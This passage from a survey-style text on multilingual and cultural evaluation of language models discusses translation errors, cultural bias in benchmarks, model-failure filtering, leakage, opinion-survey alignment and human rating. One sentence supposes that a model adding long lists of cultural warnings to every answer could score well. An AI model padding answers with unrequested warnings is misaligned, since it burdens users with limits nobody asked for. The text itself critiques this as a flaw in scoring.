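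### How much translation errors cost

A model may do worse on a translated test because it is weaker in that language or because the translation is poor. Thellmann and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They took tests that the program DeepL had translated into 20 European languages and had four language models mark the translation errors. As a check, professional translators marked 225 items in nine languages. GPT-5.2's markings matched theirs most closely, though far from perfectly.

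The researchers then looked at eight openly available models' answers to 651 item-language pairs from two knowledge tests and one maths test. Their regression controlled for whether the same model had solved the English original, as well as for the language, the test, the model and any fault in the English. A translation error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items the model had solved in English, the chance was 6 to 11 points lower.

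Some items were already faulty in English. One contains "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation has the same error. Such errors were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but the confidence interval includes zero, so they may have had no effect.

These figures apply to a single affected item. To get the effect on a whole test, they have to be multiplied by how common the errors are. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and its estimate of the drop was 6.76 points:

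0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

The eight models answered 73% of the items correctly in English and 59% in translation, a gap of 14 points. Translation errors would therefore explain about three-tenths of the gap. Faults in the English versions affected about 15% of the items but would explain only half a point. The remaining nine points or so presumably reflect weaker ability in the other languages, plus any translation errors that GPT-5.2 missed. These estimates are based on correlations, and long or complicated questions may be both harder to translate and harder to answer.

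Thellmann and colleagues also report that removing the effect of translation errors leaves the ranking of the models almost unchanged. This is little evidence that a badly translated test can still be used to pick the best model, because their regression estimates one effect of translation errors for all eight models. Removing that effect raises every model's score by a similar amount, so the method would not detect a model that copes unusually well with badly translated text.

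Peter and colleagues found a far larger effect in one case. GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on the school maths problems. About 10 points of that gap came from a scoring program that misread French number formats. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. It also raised the English score by 2 points, because some of the original questions were faulty, leaving a final gap of 1.2 points.

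That is strong evidence that the original gap was mostly false, but the new figure is probably too small. The researchers took questions that most strong models had failed and kept retranslating them, or reworded the originals, until models could solve them. They had no similar way to find mistranslated questions that models got right by luck or by guessing what the translator meant. They found one of these, in which Tuesday had become Thursday, only by reading the questions.

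Machine translation may even raise scores in a low-resource language. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, did significantly better on the machine version. The researchers suspect that the models had learned their Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would reward a model for handling a kind of Yoruba that few Yoruba speakers write. The evidence comes from only one low-resource language, but it means that adding the same few points to every translated score won't correct for bad translation.

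### What a good translation still carries

Singh and colleagues also measured how much of MMLU depends on a particular culture. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and 200 professional and volunteer annotators read them in English. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. At least three people read each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them applied the same label.

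By this measure, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and nearly three-quarters of the questions with that label required knowledge of the United States. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. The share of questions that were culturally sensitive ranged from about 3% in science, technology and mathematics to 68% in the humanities.

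One of these questions asks how a certain warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales in the United States. Unlike the ibuprofen item, it has the same correct answer everywhere, so an accurate Swahili translation can keep the English answer key. But it isn't a good test of whether a model would be useful to a shopkeeper in Dar es Salaam.

Global MMLU contains all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions in 42 languages. Professionals translated or edited questions in 14 of them and volunteers in 11, while 16, including Hausa, have only machine translation. Yukhymenko and colleagues criticise it for translating questions and answers separately, which left grammatical mismatches in Ukrainian. Better translation would fix those mismatches, but it would not remove questions about US law, such as those on the Uniform Commercial Code.

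To test whether the cultural slant affects model rankings, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, first on all the annotated questions and then separately on the sensitive and the neutral ones. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places. On the neutral questions, 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 places. The 7.3 places are the total for all 14 models, or about half a place each, though the paper's introduction can give the impression that a typical model moved seven places. Rankings changed more in French than in most languages, by 13 places in total.

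Even this modest difference may have little to do with culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the set used for the original ranking, so a ranking based on them was bound to be similar to the original. The sensitive set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier. It is also 56% humanities, compared with 10% of the neutral set, so a model that is good at history and bad at maths would rank higher on it regardless of what it knew about other cultures.

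A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, allows a fairer comparison because it has 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions per language, with a similar mix of subjects in each half. The rank changes the paper lists for seven models in 15 languages add up to 40 places on the sensitive half and 56 on the neutral half, so rankings no longer change more on sensitive questions. There is solid evidence that MMLU leans heavily towards the United States, but only weak evidence that this affects which model wins.

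It still makes sense to report the two kinds of question separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend. In the Lite version, the models scored lower on the sensitive questions, and their scores varied more between languages.

Han and colleagues instead deleted the culturally sensitive items. They used GPT-4o to flag translations in which a change of culture might change the answer. If an item was flagged or scored too low for translation quality in one language, they removed it from all 61 to keep the languages parallel. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, lost 28% of its items, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lost none. Each language added to a parallel test gives every item another chance of being removed, and the remaining questions tend to be those least tied to any particular place.

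### Questions from the place itself

Local exams are a ready source of untranslated questions. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024), the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school and university exams, professional certifications and licences such as driving tests. Software extracted most of the new questions, and native speakers checked them against the original documents. The exams came with answers, so the team didn't have to decide what was correct. *MILU* (2024) likewise uses regional and state exams for Indian languages.

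Only about a third of the questions in INCLUDE, such as those in mathematics or physics, are not tied to a region. The researchers labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so a general question in a Greek history exam counts as cultural. They also warn that subjects and difficulty vary between languages. One country's exam may be easy enough for nearly everyone to pass, while another's is hard because it is used to select a few students for university.

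For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 reasoning questions with short answers in French, Spanish and Chinese, instead of using exams. The questions cover wordplay, features of the language, local traditions and maths that depends on local knowledge. One Spanish question asks for flight dates for a trip to Cancún that includes the Día de la Candelaria and two full weekends at the beach. Answering it requires knowing the date of the holiday as well as counting days.

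The writers also translated 580 of these questions into English, reversing the usual direction so that the comparison starts from the local culture. They left out the other 475 because things like French puns don't work in English. Parallel tests therefore can't include the questions most particular to a language.

| Test | Source of the questions | Languages | Parallel? | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
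| Global MMLU | English exam benchmark | 42 | Yes | Partial, in 25 languages |
| MMLU-ProX | Harder English exam benchmark | 29 | Yes | Expert review of drafts by several language models |
| MuBench | Twelve English tests | 61 | Yes | Samples in 17 languages |
| GaoYao | Mostly existing tests, two newly localised | 26 | In part | Native professionals for the localised tests |
| INCLUDE | Local exams | 44 | No | Native speakers for the newly collected questions |
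| MultiNRC | Native writers | 3 | Only with English, for 580 items | Two rounds of native review |

These tests overlap more than is clear from their names. Liu and colleagues' GaoYao contains INCLUDE, MMMLU and MGSM, and Romanou and colleagues took 39.8% of their questions from earlier published tests. A model's high scores on several of these benchmarks may therefore come partly from the same questions.

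### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Fabbri and colleagues tested every new question on five leading models of the time and kept it only if at least three failed. This filtering keeps a test from being too easy when it is released, but it also changes what the scores mean.

At most two of the five models correctly answered each question kept in MultiNRC, so the five could not have averaged more than 40% on the kept set. Because the questions were chosen for having made models fail, a low score on MultiNRC doesn't show that models fail most questions a French speaker might ask.

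The filter also puts the five models at a disadvantage against others. Suppose each of them answers half of all questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each question then has 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and the filter keeps questions with any of the 16 patterns that have at most two right answers. Those 16 patterns contain 80 answers, of which 25 are right, so each filtering model scores 31% on the kept questions. An equally good sixth model that was not used in the filtering still scores 50%.

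Real models often fail the same questions, which reduces the handicap by an unknown amount. In the published ranking, OpenAI's o3-pro came first with 49% and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five filtering models and o3-pro was not, so the filter alone could explain the difference.

The filter also makes comparisons between languages less reliable. If models are better in French than in Chinese, it removes more of the easy French questions and brings the two scores closer together. It may also distort the comparison with English, where models scored about 10 points higher on the maths questions. Some questions probably passed the filter because their original wording happened to confuse the models, which might do better on a translation. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because the questions about traditions went through the same filter and were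 not much easier in English.

When most strong models "fail" a question, the answer key may be wrong, so filtering for these questions will leave a set with a larger share of wrong keys than the original unless someone checks them. Fabbri and colleagues had one group of native speakers review the questions and answers and another confirm that the models had really failed. An evaluator who wants a hard test without the other problems of filtering could filter with models that will not appear in the ranking, or publish results for the rejected questions too.

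### When the test is in the training data

A test item has leaked if a model's training text contains it. The model may then remember the answer without being able to work it out, so its score on that item is no evidence of how it would handle a new question.

Translating a test gives only limited protection against models having already seen the answers. MMLU has been on the web in English since 2020, and a model that remembers an answer in English may be able to use it when the question arrives in German. Exam questions are often online with their answers long before a researcher collects them. Questions newly written by native speakers are unseen at first, but they can also enter training data once their writers publish them, as Fabbri and colleagues did.

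Leakage matters even more when evaluators compare languages, because it is unlikely to affect them all equally. Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions in each of two languages without having seen them, but has memorised a fifth of the test in the first language. It will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76% in the first language and 70% in the second, a six-point gap even though it is equally able in both. Popular exams in large languages have probably been copied more often than those in small ones, which would make low-resource languages look worse.

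Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months to reduce the risk that models had already seen the questions. This gives evaluators some questions that recent models can't have seen in the benchmark, though the models may have seen the original exams. Liu and colleagues had a language model reword the questions in one part of GaoYao so that systems could not rely on familiar phrases. Rewording makes memorised sentences less useful, but a system that remembers the relevant fact can still use it to answer.

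Keeping some items private is safer if the evaluator and developer agree on what happens to them, because testing a model through its online service sends the questions to the developer's computers. Recording when each item first appeared anywhere also helps. The evaluator can then compare a model's scores in each language on items from before and after its training data ends. If the newer items are about as difficult as the older ones, a sharp fall in scores on them suggests leakage.

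## Testing knowledge of local culture and norms

"Cultural evaluation" can mean testing whether a model knows facts about a culture, whether it applies that culture's norms when a task calls for them, or whether its answers express the values that people in the culture hold. These need different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

Many people in Türkiye, for example, find it disrespectful to throw bread away. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, use this custom in a test that covers ten countries. An evaluator could build three quite different items around it (the questions are invented):

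| Ability | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a fact | "How do people in Türkiye feel about throwing bread away?" | Describes the taboo |
| Applying a norm | "Plan the clean-up after our office party in Ankara. Leftover bread can go in the bin." | Raises the problem unprompted |
| Expressing values | "How important is it to follow the customs your family handed down?" | Over many runs, answers in the same proportions as people in Türkiye |

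### Facts, and what they mean to people

BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of everyday knowledge, is an early example of asking about a culture directly. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found that it includes the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?", although people there don't celebrate Thanksgiving. This is probably because BLEnD uses much the same questions for many regions.

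*MSQA* (2026) draws its 1,064 short questions from local sources in 11 languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly and 29.6% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 2.6%. Current models still get many cultural facts wrong, and this one rarely declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Short answers are easy to mark but leave out why a custom matters. OpenAI's IndQA benchmark (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025) uses longer answers. For the benchmark, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions on ten subjects, from food to law, in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric that assigns points to each criterion. An LLM judge decides which criteria a model's answer meets, and the score is the share of available points earned.

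Suppose a rubric for a question about a wedding custom gives 5 points for explaining the custom's meaning, 3 for naming the communities that practise it and 2 for not confusing it with a similar custom. An answer that misses only the meaning scores 5/10, although it meets two of the three criteria. The weights reflect what one expert thinks matters most, and another might choose different ones.

OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages, because each language has different questions. It also warns about comparisons between companies, because it used only its own models to filter the questions. Like MultiNRC, IndQA includes only questions that most of a few chosen models failed.

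OpenAI recommends using IndQA to track progress within one family of models, but the filter distorts those comparisons too. GPT-4o was one of the models used for the filtering, so a later model that wasn't used will seem to have improved on it more than it really has. Comparing two models that both came out after the filtering avoids this problem.

### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues tested how much the format of a question matters. Their benchmark has 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. One question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The researchers asked every question in English and in Igbo, first with four options and then as an open question requiring an answer of two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist scored the open answers to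 59 of the questions.

On those 59, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its open answers were fully accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% on multiple choice and 26.0% on open answers. Both are older models, so the gap between the two formats is more informative than the scores.

Blind guessing can't explain a gap this large. If GPT-4o mini had known a share k of the answers and guessed among four options for the rest, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 0.87 implies that k is about 83%, far above 2.3%.

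More likely, many wrong options are easy to reject. One question is about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family. In one wrong option, resources must be given out in strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard the proverb could guess that this isn't traditional Igbo wisdom. Even the weakest small model in the study scored 96.8% on the English multiple-choice questions. An evaluator can check for this problem by showing a model the options without the question. If it still scores well above 25%, the options themselves reveal the answer.

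The researchers also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,238 open answers from the other seven models. The agreement scores in the table are corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion (scored 0 to 2) | Linguist's average | LLM judge's average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Depth | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
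| Quality of the language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The judge model could tell good Igbo from bad, but it gave about ten times as much credit for accuracy as the linguist did. This isn't surprising, since only a quarter of the model's own answers to these questions were fully accurate.

Some of the gap may come from the linguist, though. Only one linguist scored the answers, and was told to give the lower score when in doubt. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for accuracy and depth. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be deep. This would explain the shared zeros, but not why no accurate answer scored lower on depth, especially when answers were only two to four sentences long. The linguist may in effect have used one overall judgment for both scores.

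These doubts don't change the main finding that both raters put GPT-4o mini's explanations far below its multiple-choice score. Even the lenient judge gave the explanations only 0.67 out of 2 for accuracy, about a third of the marks.

Most of the models had about the same low accuracy in English as in Igbo, so their errors came from missing knowledge and better Igbo would not have helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. Its accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo.

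### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

Critics often object that tests of cultural facts measure trivia, because someone can know the facts about a culture and still offend people in it. NormAd, from 2024, moved closer to real situations by describing someone's behaviour and asking the model whether it was socially acceptable. But asking this directs the model to look for a broken norm, which users' questions rarely do.

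Choi and colleagues measured how much the hint helps. They asked directly about 200 customs and taboos, 20 for each of ten countries, then hid each one in five longer requests about something else, as with the bread in the party plan. Ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when asked directly, but only 49.9% when it was hidden. Every model did worse on the hidden version. This is good evidence for the objection, since the customs were the same and only the task changed.

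| Share of hidden problems recognised | All ten countries | United States | South Korea | India | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 90% | 89% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 88% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 85% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 56% | 31% | 14% | 19% |
| Average of ten models | 50% | 70% | 60% | 38% | 39% |

Small differences in score could easily be due to chance. With 100 requests per country, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way for a score of 63%. The true margin is wider because the requests come in groups of five about the same custom and so aren't independent.

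The score also has no penalty for false alarms, so a model that added a long list of cultural warnings to every answer could score very well and still be tiresome to use. Adding requests with no hidden problem would reveal this. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests a related weakness. It counts how often a model mistakes a universal norm for a local one and, separately, how often it does the reverse. Criticizing someone in Brazil about bread, for example, would be mistaking a local norm for a universal one.

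*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason from cultural knowledge to a practical answer. The benchmark has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. In one example, the model has to work out which Chinese festival falls in late August, recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise, and recommend suitable flowers. Answers are short enough for an LLM judge to check against an answer key.

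The best score at publication was 44.48%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Without search it scored 37.89%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.59%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.70%). The gain from searching suggests that missing facts cause some of the failures, so fact tests measure knowledge that a model needs, though that knowledge is not enough by itself.

The 44% is another score on deliberately hard questions. Whenever two of three older models could answer a draft question, Lin and colleagues asked their writers to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there. They also removed every item that all 15 tested set-ups answered correctly. Their split into easy, medium and hard items is also circular. An item counts as easy if at least ten of the same 15 set-ups answered it correctly, so the best set-up's score of 93% on the easy items is to be expected.

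Translating the items into English lowered the best score by 8 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural nuance. A simpler explanation may be that it removes a clue to which country the question is about. The items usually don't name the country, and a question written in Serbian gives a strong hint that disappears in English. The model may then apply another country's customs even if it has learned the right ones. Repeating the English test with the country named would separate the two explanations.

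Newer models do better on some of these tasks but not all. In *CultureForest* (2026), which tests reasoning with cultural norms, GPT-5.2 scored 92% on easy items, 53% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones. On the hard items, its scores for the best and worst cultures differed by 83 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to chance if certain cultures have only a few hard items.

### When a refusal shows no understanding

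The other part of Choi and colleagues' benchmark tests whether models refuse harmful requests that refer to local institutions, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Evaluators usually report how often a model gave harmful help. But a model can avoid giving harmful help without having understood the request. Here are two models' responses to 100 harmful requests (invented figures):

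| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful help | 10 | 10 |
| Understands and refuses | 85 | 20 |
| Replies with something irrelevant or incoherent | 5 | 70 |

Both models gave harmful help 10% of the time, so they would look equally safe. But Model B would probably be just as useless for innocent questions, and it could become more dangerous once its developer improved its grasp of the language.

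Choi and colleagues found this pattern among 27 models built for particular countries. The less often a model gave harmful help, the more often it gave irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly arithmetic, since a reply can't be in both groups. It is more convincing that, of seven local models that gave harmful help less than 35% of the time, four produced more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. One French model gave harmful help 8% of the time, but it also scored close to chance on Global MMLU, so it probably understood little of what it read.

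The ten leading international models almost never gave irrelevant replies, so this problem mainly concerns smaller models. Even for large models, refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to cultural awareness. Grok 4.20 gave harmful help in about 31% of cases, better than the average of 45%, yet recognised only 25% of the hidden cultural problems. Training on a local language did not guarantee awareness either, as most of the local models recognised fewer than 15% of these problems.

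Evaluators should therefore report harmful help, proper refusals and irrelevant replies separately, and measure cultural awareness only on answers that engage with the request.

### Comparing a model's opinions with a country's

Values have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with opinion surveys. In Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. They called the dataset GlobalOpinionQA. For each question they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and the share of people in each country who had chosen it. The similarity between model m and country c is the average over all n questions:

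S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − D(P, Q)]

Here P is the model's distribution on a question, Q is the country's, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ), with M = (P + Q)/2

M is the midpoint between the two distributions, and D measures how far each lies from it. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

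One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else is counted as choosing democracy, the model's similarity is about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. Even the similarity with the United States is not high, because Americans were split fairly evenly and the model put nearly all its probability on one answer.

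Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak those languages. Telling the model to answer as someone from a given country made its answers more like those of people there, but it sometimes relied on stereotypes. When told to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time. About 31% of Russians had said so, and 42% had called it acceptable.

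The results describe a single model from 2023, but the method is still in use. A model's answers can seem close to those of people in a country without reflecting anything about that country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that when models answered for different countries, their value profiles clustered near the middle of almost every scale. Countries whose people hold views near the middle will then look well represented. Evaluators should check how close a model's answers are to those of people in each country, and also whether the answers differ between countries in the way that people's do.

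### When the format changes the opinion

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such tests measure a stable property of models. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

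They found similar instability in a less direct test, in which the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking them to answer as a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

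The researchers also re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when all four options favoured one country or the other, but it chose "no preference" every time once they added that option. This shows how much the available options matter, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial. Developers train models to give acceptable answers to this kind of question, and a neutral option may hide a leaning that would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

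Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries and compared their answers with national survey averages. The models were 6.1 times as far from these averages as the countries were from one another, or 1.9 times with an optimised prompt. These ratios are hard to interpret because averages tend towards the middle of a scale, while each model gave essentially one answer per question. A real Nigerian's answers might well be further from the Nigerian average than the Pakistani average is. A fairer comparison would also average many answers from each model.

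*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that how close a model appears to a country's values can depend heavily on how its answers are generated. Libovický gave four small open models questions from the World Values Survey and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and people's average answers. Between countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A small Mistral model using reasoning was 0.022 from the United States when many answers were sampled, about as close as another Western country. When only its most probable answer was used, it was 0.188 away, much further than Iran is.

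Even the closer match was partly superficial. People's opinions on different questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far the pattern of these correlations in a model's answers differed from the pattern among people. The distance between countries was at most 0.95, but for the Mistral model it was 1.62. A model can match the average answer to each question without resembling any real population. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers and reporting several measures.

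*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to Khan and colleagues, though it does not address them directly. It tested twenty models on short scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, varying the topic, the role the model played and the randomness of its answers. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same, so an evaluator can reasonably say that one model leans more towards tradition than another.

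This helps less than it may seem to, because an evaluator needs the model's actual position on the scale to say that it is closer to Americans than to Nigerians, and that position is what changes.

Differences between languages can also depend on how the questions are worded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a political questionnaire and found that models' answers to the two versions correlated above 0.9. Yet some differences between languages shrank or changed direction, and a 2.1-point difference towards the economic right disappeared. Small changes in individual answers can add up when an evaluator subtracts one language's total from another's.

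Models' decisions in concrete scenarios seem to vary less with prompt wording than their answers to abstract questions about values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but scores from decisions in everyday scenarios by only 2.5%. Testing a model's advice is a better way to find out how it will advise people than giving it a values questionnaire.

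### Whose culture a score describes

Most of these tests treat a country as a single culture. This makes sense for laws and public institutions, which follow national borders, but much less for religion, family life or manners. For example, 42% of Russians surveyed accepted sex outside marriage and 31% rejected it, so the survey gives no single "Russian view" to test a model against. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides such divisions. Choi and colleagues represent India through Hindi alone, so a low score for India could reflect weak Hindi, poor knowledge of Hindi-speaking regions or poor knowledge of the whole country. IndQA improves on this by covering 12 languages, though speakers of one language can also belong to different cultures.

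Testing knowledge of regional differences within a country requires questions whose correct answers vary by region. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as someone from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. This result can't show whether the models knew how the states differ, because the correct option was the same for both. The question writers avoided customs that vary by region because they would have led to several valid answers.

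Small groups of experts also decide what these tests count as local culture. IndQA's experts include an award-winning screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies temples in Odisha. They are well placed to write about film, chess and temples, but may know less about what a farm worker's family eats for breakfast. XL-SafetyBench had two native-speaking reviewers for each country, all with university degrees, and half of the reviewers also co-wrote the paper. CulturALL relied on 15 volunteers for its 51 countries and regions. For Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese, it used Chinese volunteers who had studied the languages. Some of its draft items came from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and may describe what Chinese visitors notice about a place more than what its residents know.

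Expert review still catches false claims and bad translations, and few non-experts could write a rubric on Odishan temples. It is harder to keep reviewers from removing real disagreement. Uzor and colleagues revised or dropped every item on which their native speakers disagreed, which made the answer key clear but made the culture look more unanimous than it is. For everyday customs, an evaluator can ask a few dozen residents of different ages, classes and religions whether they accept the proposed answer before adopting it. If a third of them reject it, the evaluator should treat the question as contested and give credit to a model that says people differ.

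## Having people rate the answers

Researchers check every other method of judging open-ended answers against human ratings. The evaluator recruits raters, chooses criteria and a form of verdict, trains the raters on examples, has several of them rate the same answers, checks how well they agree, and decides how to handle disagreements. Recruitment matters most, because no later statistic can make up for raters who don't know the dialect or the subject.

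### Finding the right raters

"Native speaker" is too loose a requirement for raters. To judge the Hausa answer about a child's fever, an evaluator needs people who speak Hausa every day in or near Kano, and someone who knows how Nigerian clinics treat malaria. These will often be different people, so a nurse can check the medical content while several parents judge whether the answer is clear.

Dialect needs its own check. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly "shared tasks", which give many systems the same test. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human scores dropped significantly for translations into Egyptian Arabic because the models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. The paper gives this as an example of what automatic scoring can miss. Raters who consider formal Arabic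 better than dialect might also have missed it.

A short screening test works better than asking prospective raters how well they speak a language. The evaluator shows them a few answers with planted faults, such as the wrong dialect, a rude form of address or an incorrect dose, and hires those who find the faults. The faults should be clear, because screening on contested questions will select raters who share the evaluator's opinions.

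Even a careful recruiter can end up with a narrow group of raters. For *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had native speakers in 15 places rate translations of marketing emails, with five raters per language. They specified the country as well as the language, so the raters for Spanish lived in Mexico and those for Russian lived in Kazakhstan. But all five Dutch raters had bachelor's degrees and four were men, while all five Afrikaans raters were women. A difference between the Dutch and Afrikaans scores could therefore come from the translations or from the raters.

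### Choosing criteria

A single score for "quality" doesn't show why an answer is good or bad. A clumsy answer with the right drug dose and a fluent one with the wrong dose might both get 4 out of 7. Separate scores for accuracy and fluency show the difference.

For open-ended questions, Kocmi and colleagues used three criteria, which were whether the answer follows the instructions, reads naturally and is coherent. They started with 100 questions in English, writing some themselves and editing others that language models had drafted. One is a request for a news report about the opening of a shopping complex. Language models then adapted the questions for the other locales, and people reviewed the results, giving 20 combinations of language, country and script. Of the 100 questions, 46 mention something specific to the language or country.

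People rated 16 models' answers to 46 of the questions (not the same 46) in ten languages, 7,360 answers in total. The organisers left out the other questions partly because some led to very long answers, so the results may not hold for long texts. Raters scored each criterion from 1 to 7.

| Model | Naturalness | Following instructions | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 | 6.13 |
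| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.65 | 6.17 | 6.09 | 5.97 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.74 | 6.06 | 6.08 | 5.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B (tenth) | 5.57 | 6.10 | 5.95 | 5.87 |
| Mistral 7B (last) | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.27 |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the pattern is still useful. The top ten are only 0.26 points apart. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 (an assumed figure), a model's average over 460 answers would have a margin of error of about 0.11 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the 460 answers cover only 46 questions, each asked in ten languages. GPT 4.1's lead of 0.04 over Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better model.

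All 16 models scored lowest on naturalness. The wording of the scales could partly explain this. A 7 for naturalness requires text that a native speaker might have written, and it is unclear whether that is as hard to reach as a 7 for coherence. But naturalness was also the weakest point in a separate test of summaries, which Kocmi and colleagues attributed to models using the wrong language or dialect, or leaving quotations untranslated.

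MENLO, a 2025 project by Meta, examines what makes an answer seem native. Raters judged 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties on qualities such as fluency, tone and whether the answer suits the local context. MENLO reports high agreement between raters, which suggests that people can judge fairly consistently whether an answer sounds native when a detailed rubric breaks that quality into parts.

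Evaluators should still ask for an overall rating, because it isn't always the average of the separate ratings. In Van Doren and colleagues' study, translations averaged 2.02 out of 3 for suiting the audience, 1.90 for style and 1.79 for content, but only 1.68 overall. Perhaps raters gave an otherwise decent email a low overall score because of one bad pun.

The 2026 task doesn't directly show whether naturalness has improved. WMT26 (2026) covered 24 languages and was open only to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are far smaller than leading chatbots. The organisers announced a mix of automatic and human evaluation. But according to *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), the official score for open-ended answers is a pass rate on a set of rules, decided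 by a majority vote of three LLM judges. This pass rate can't be compared with a human rating of naturalness from 1 to 7.

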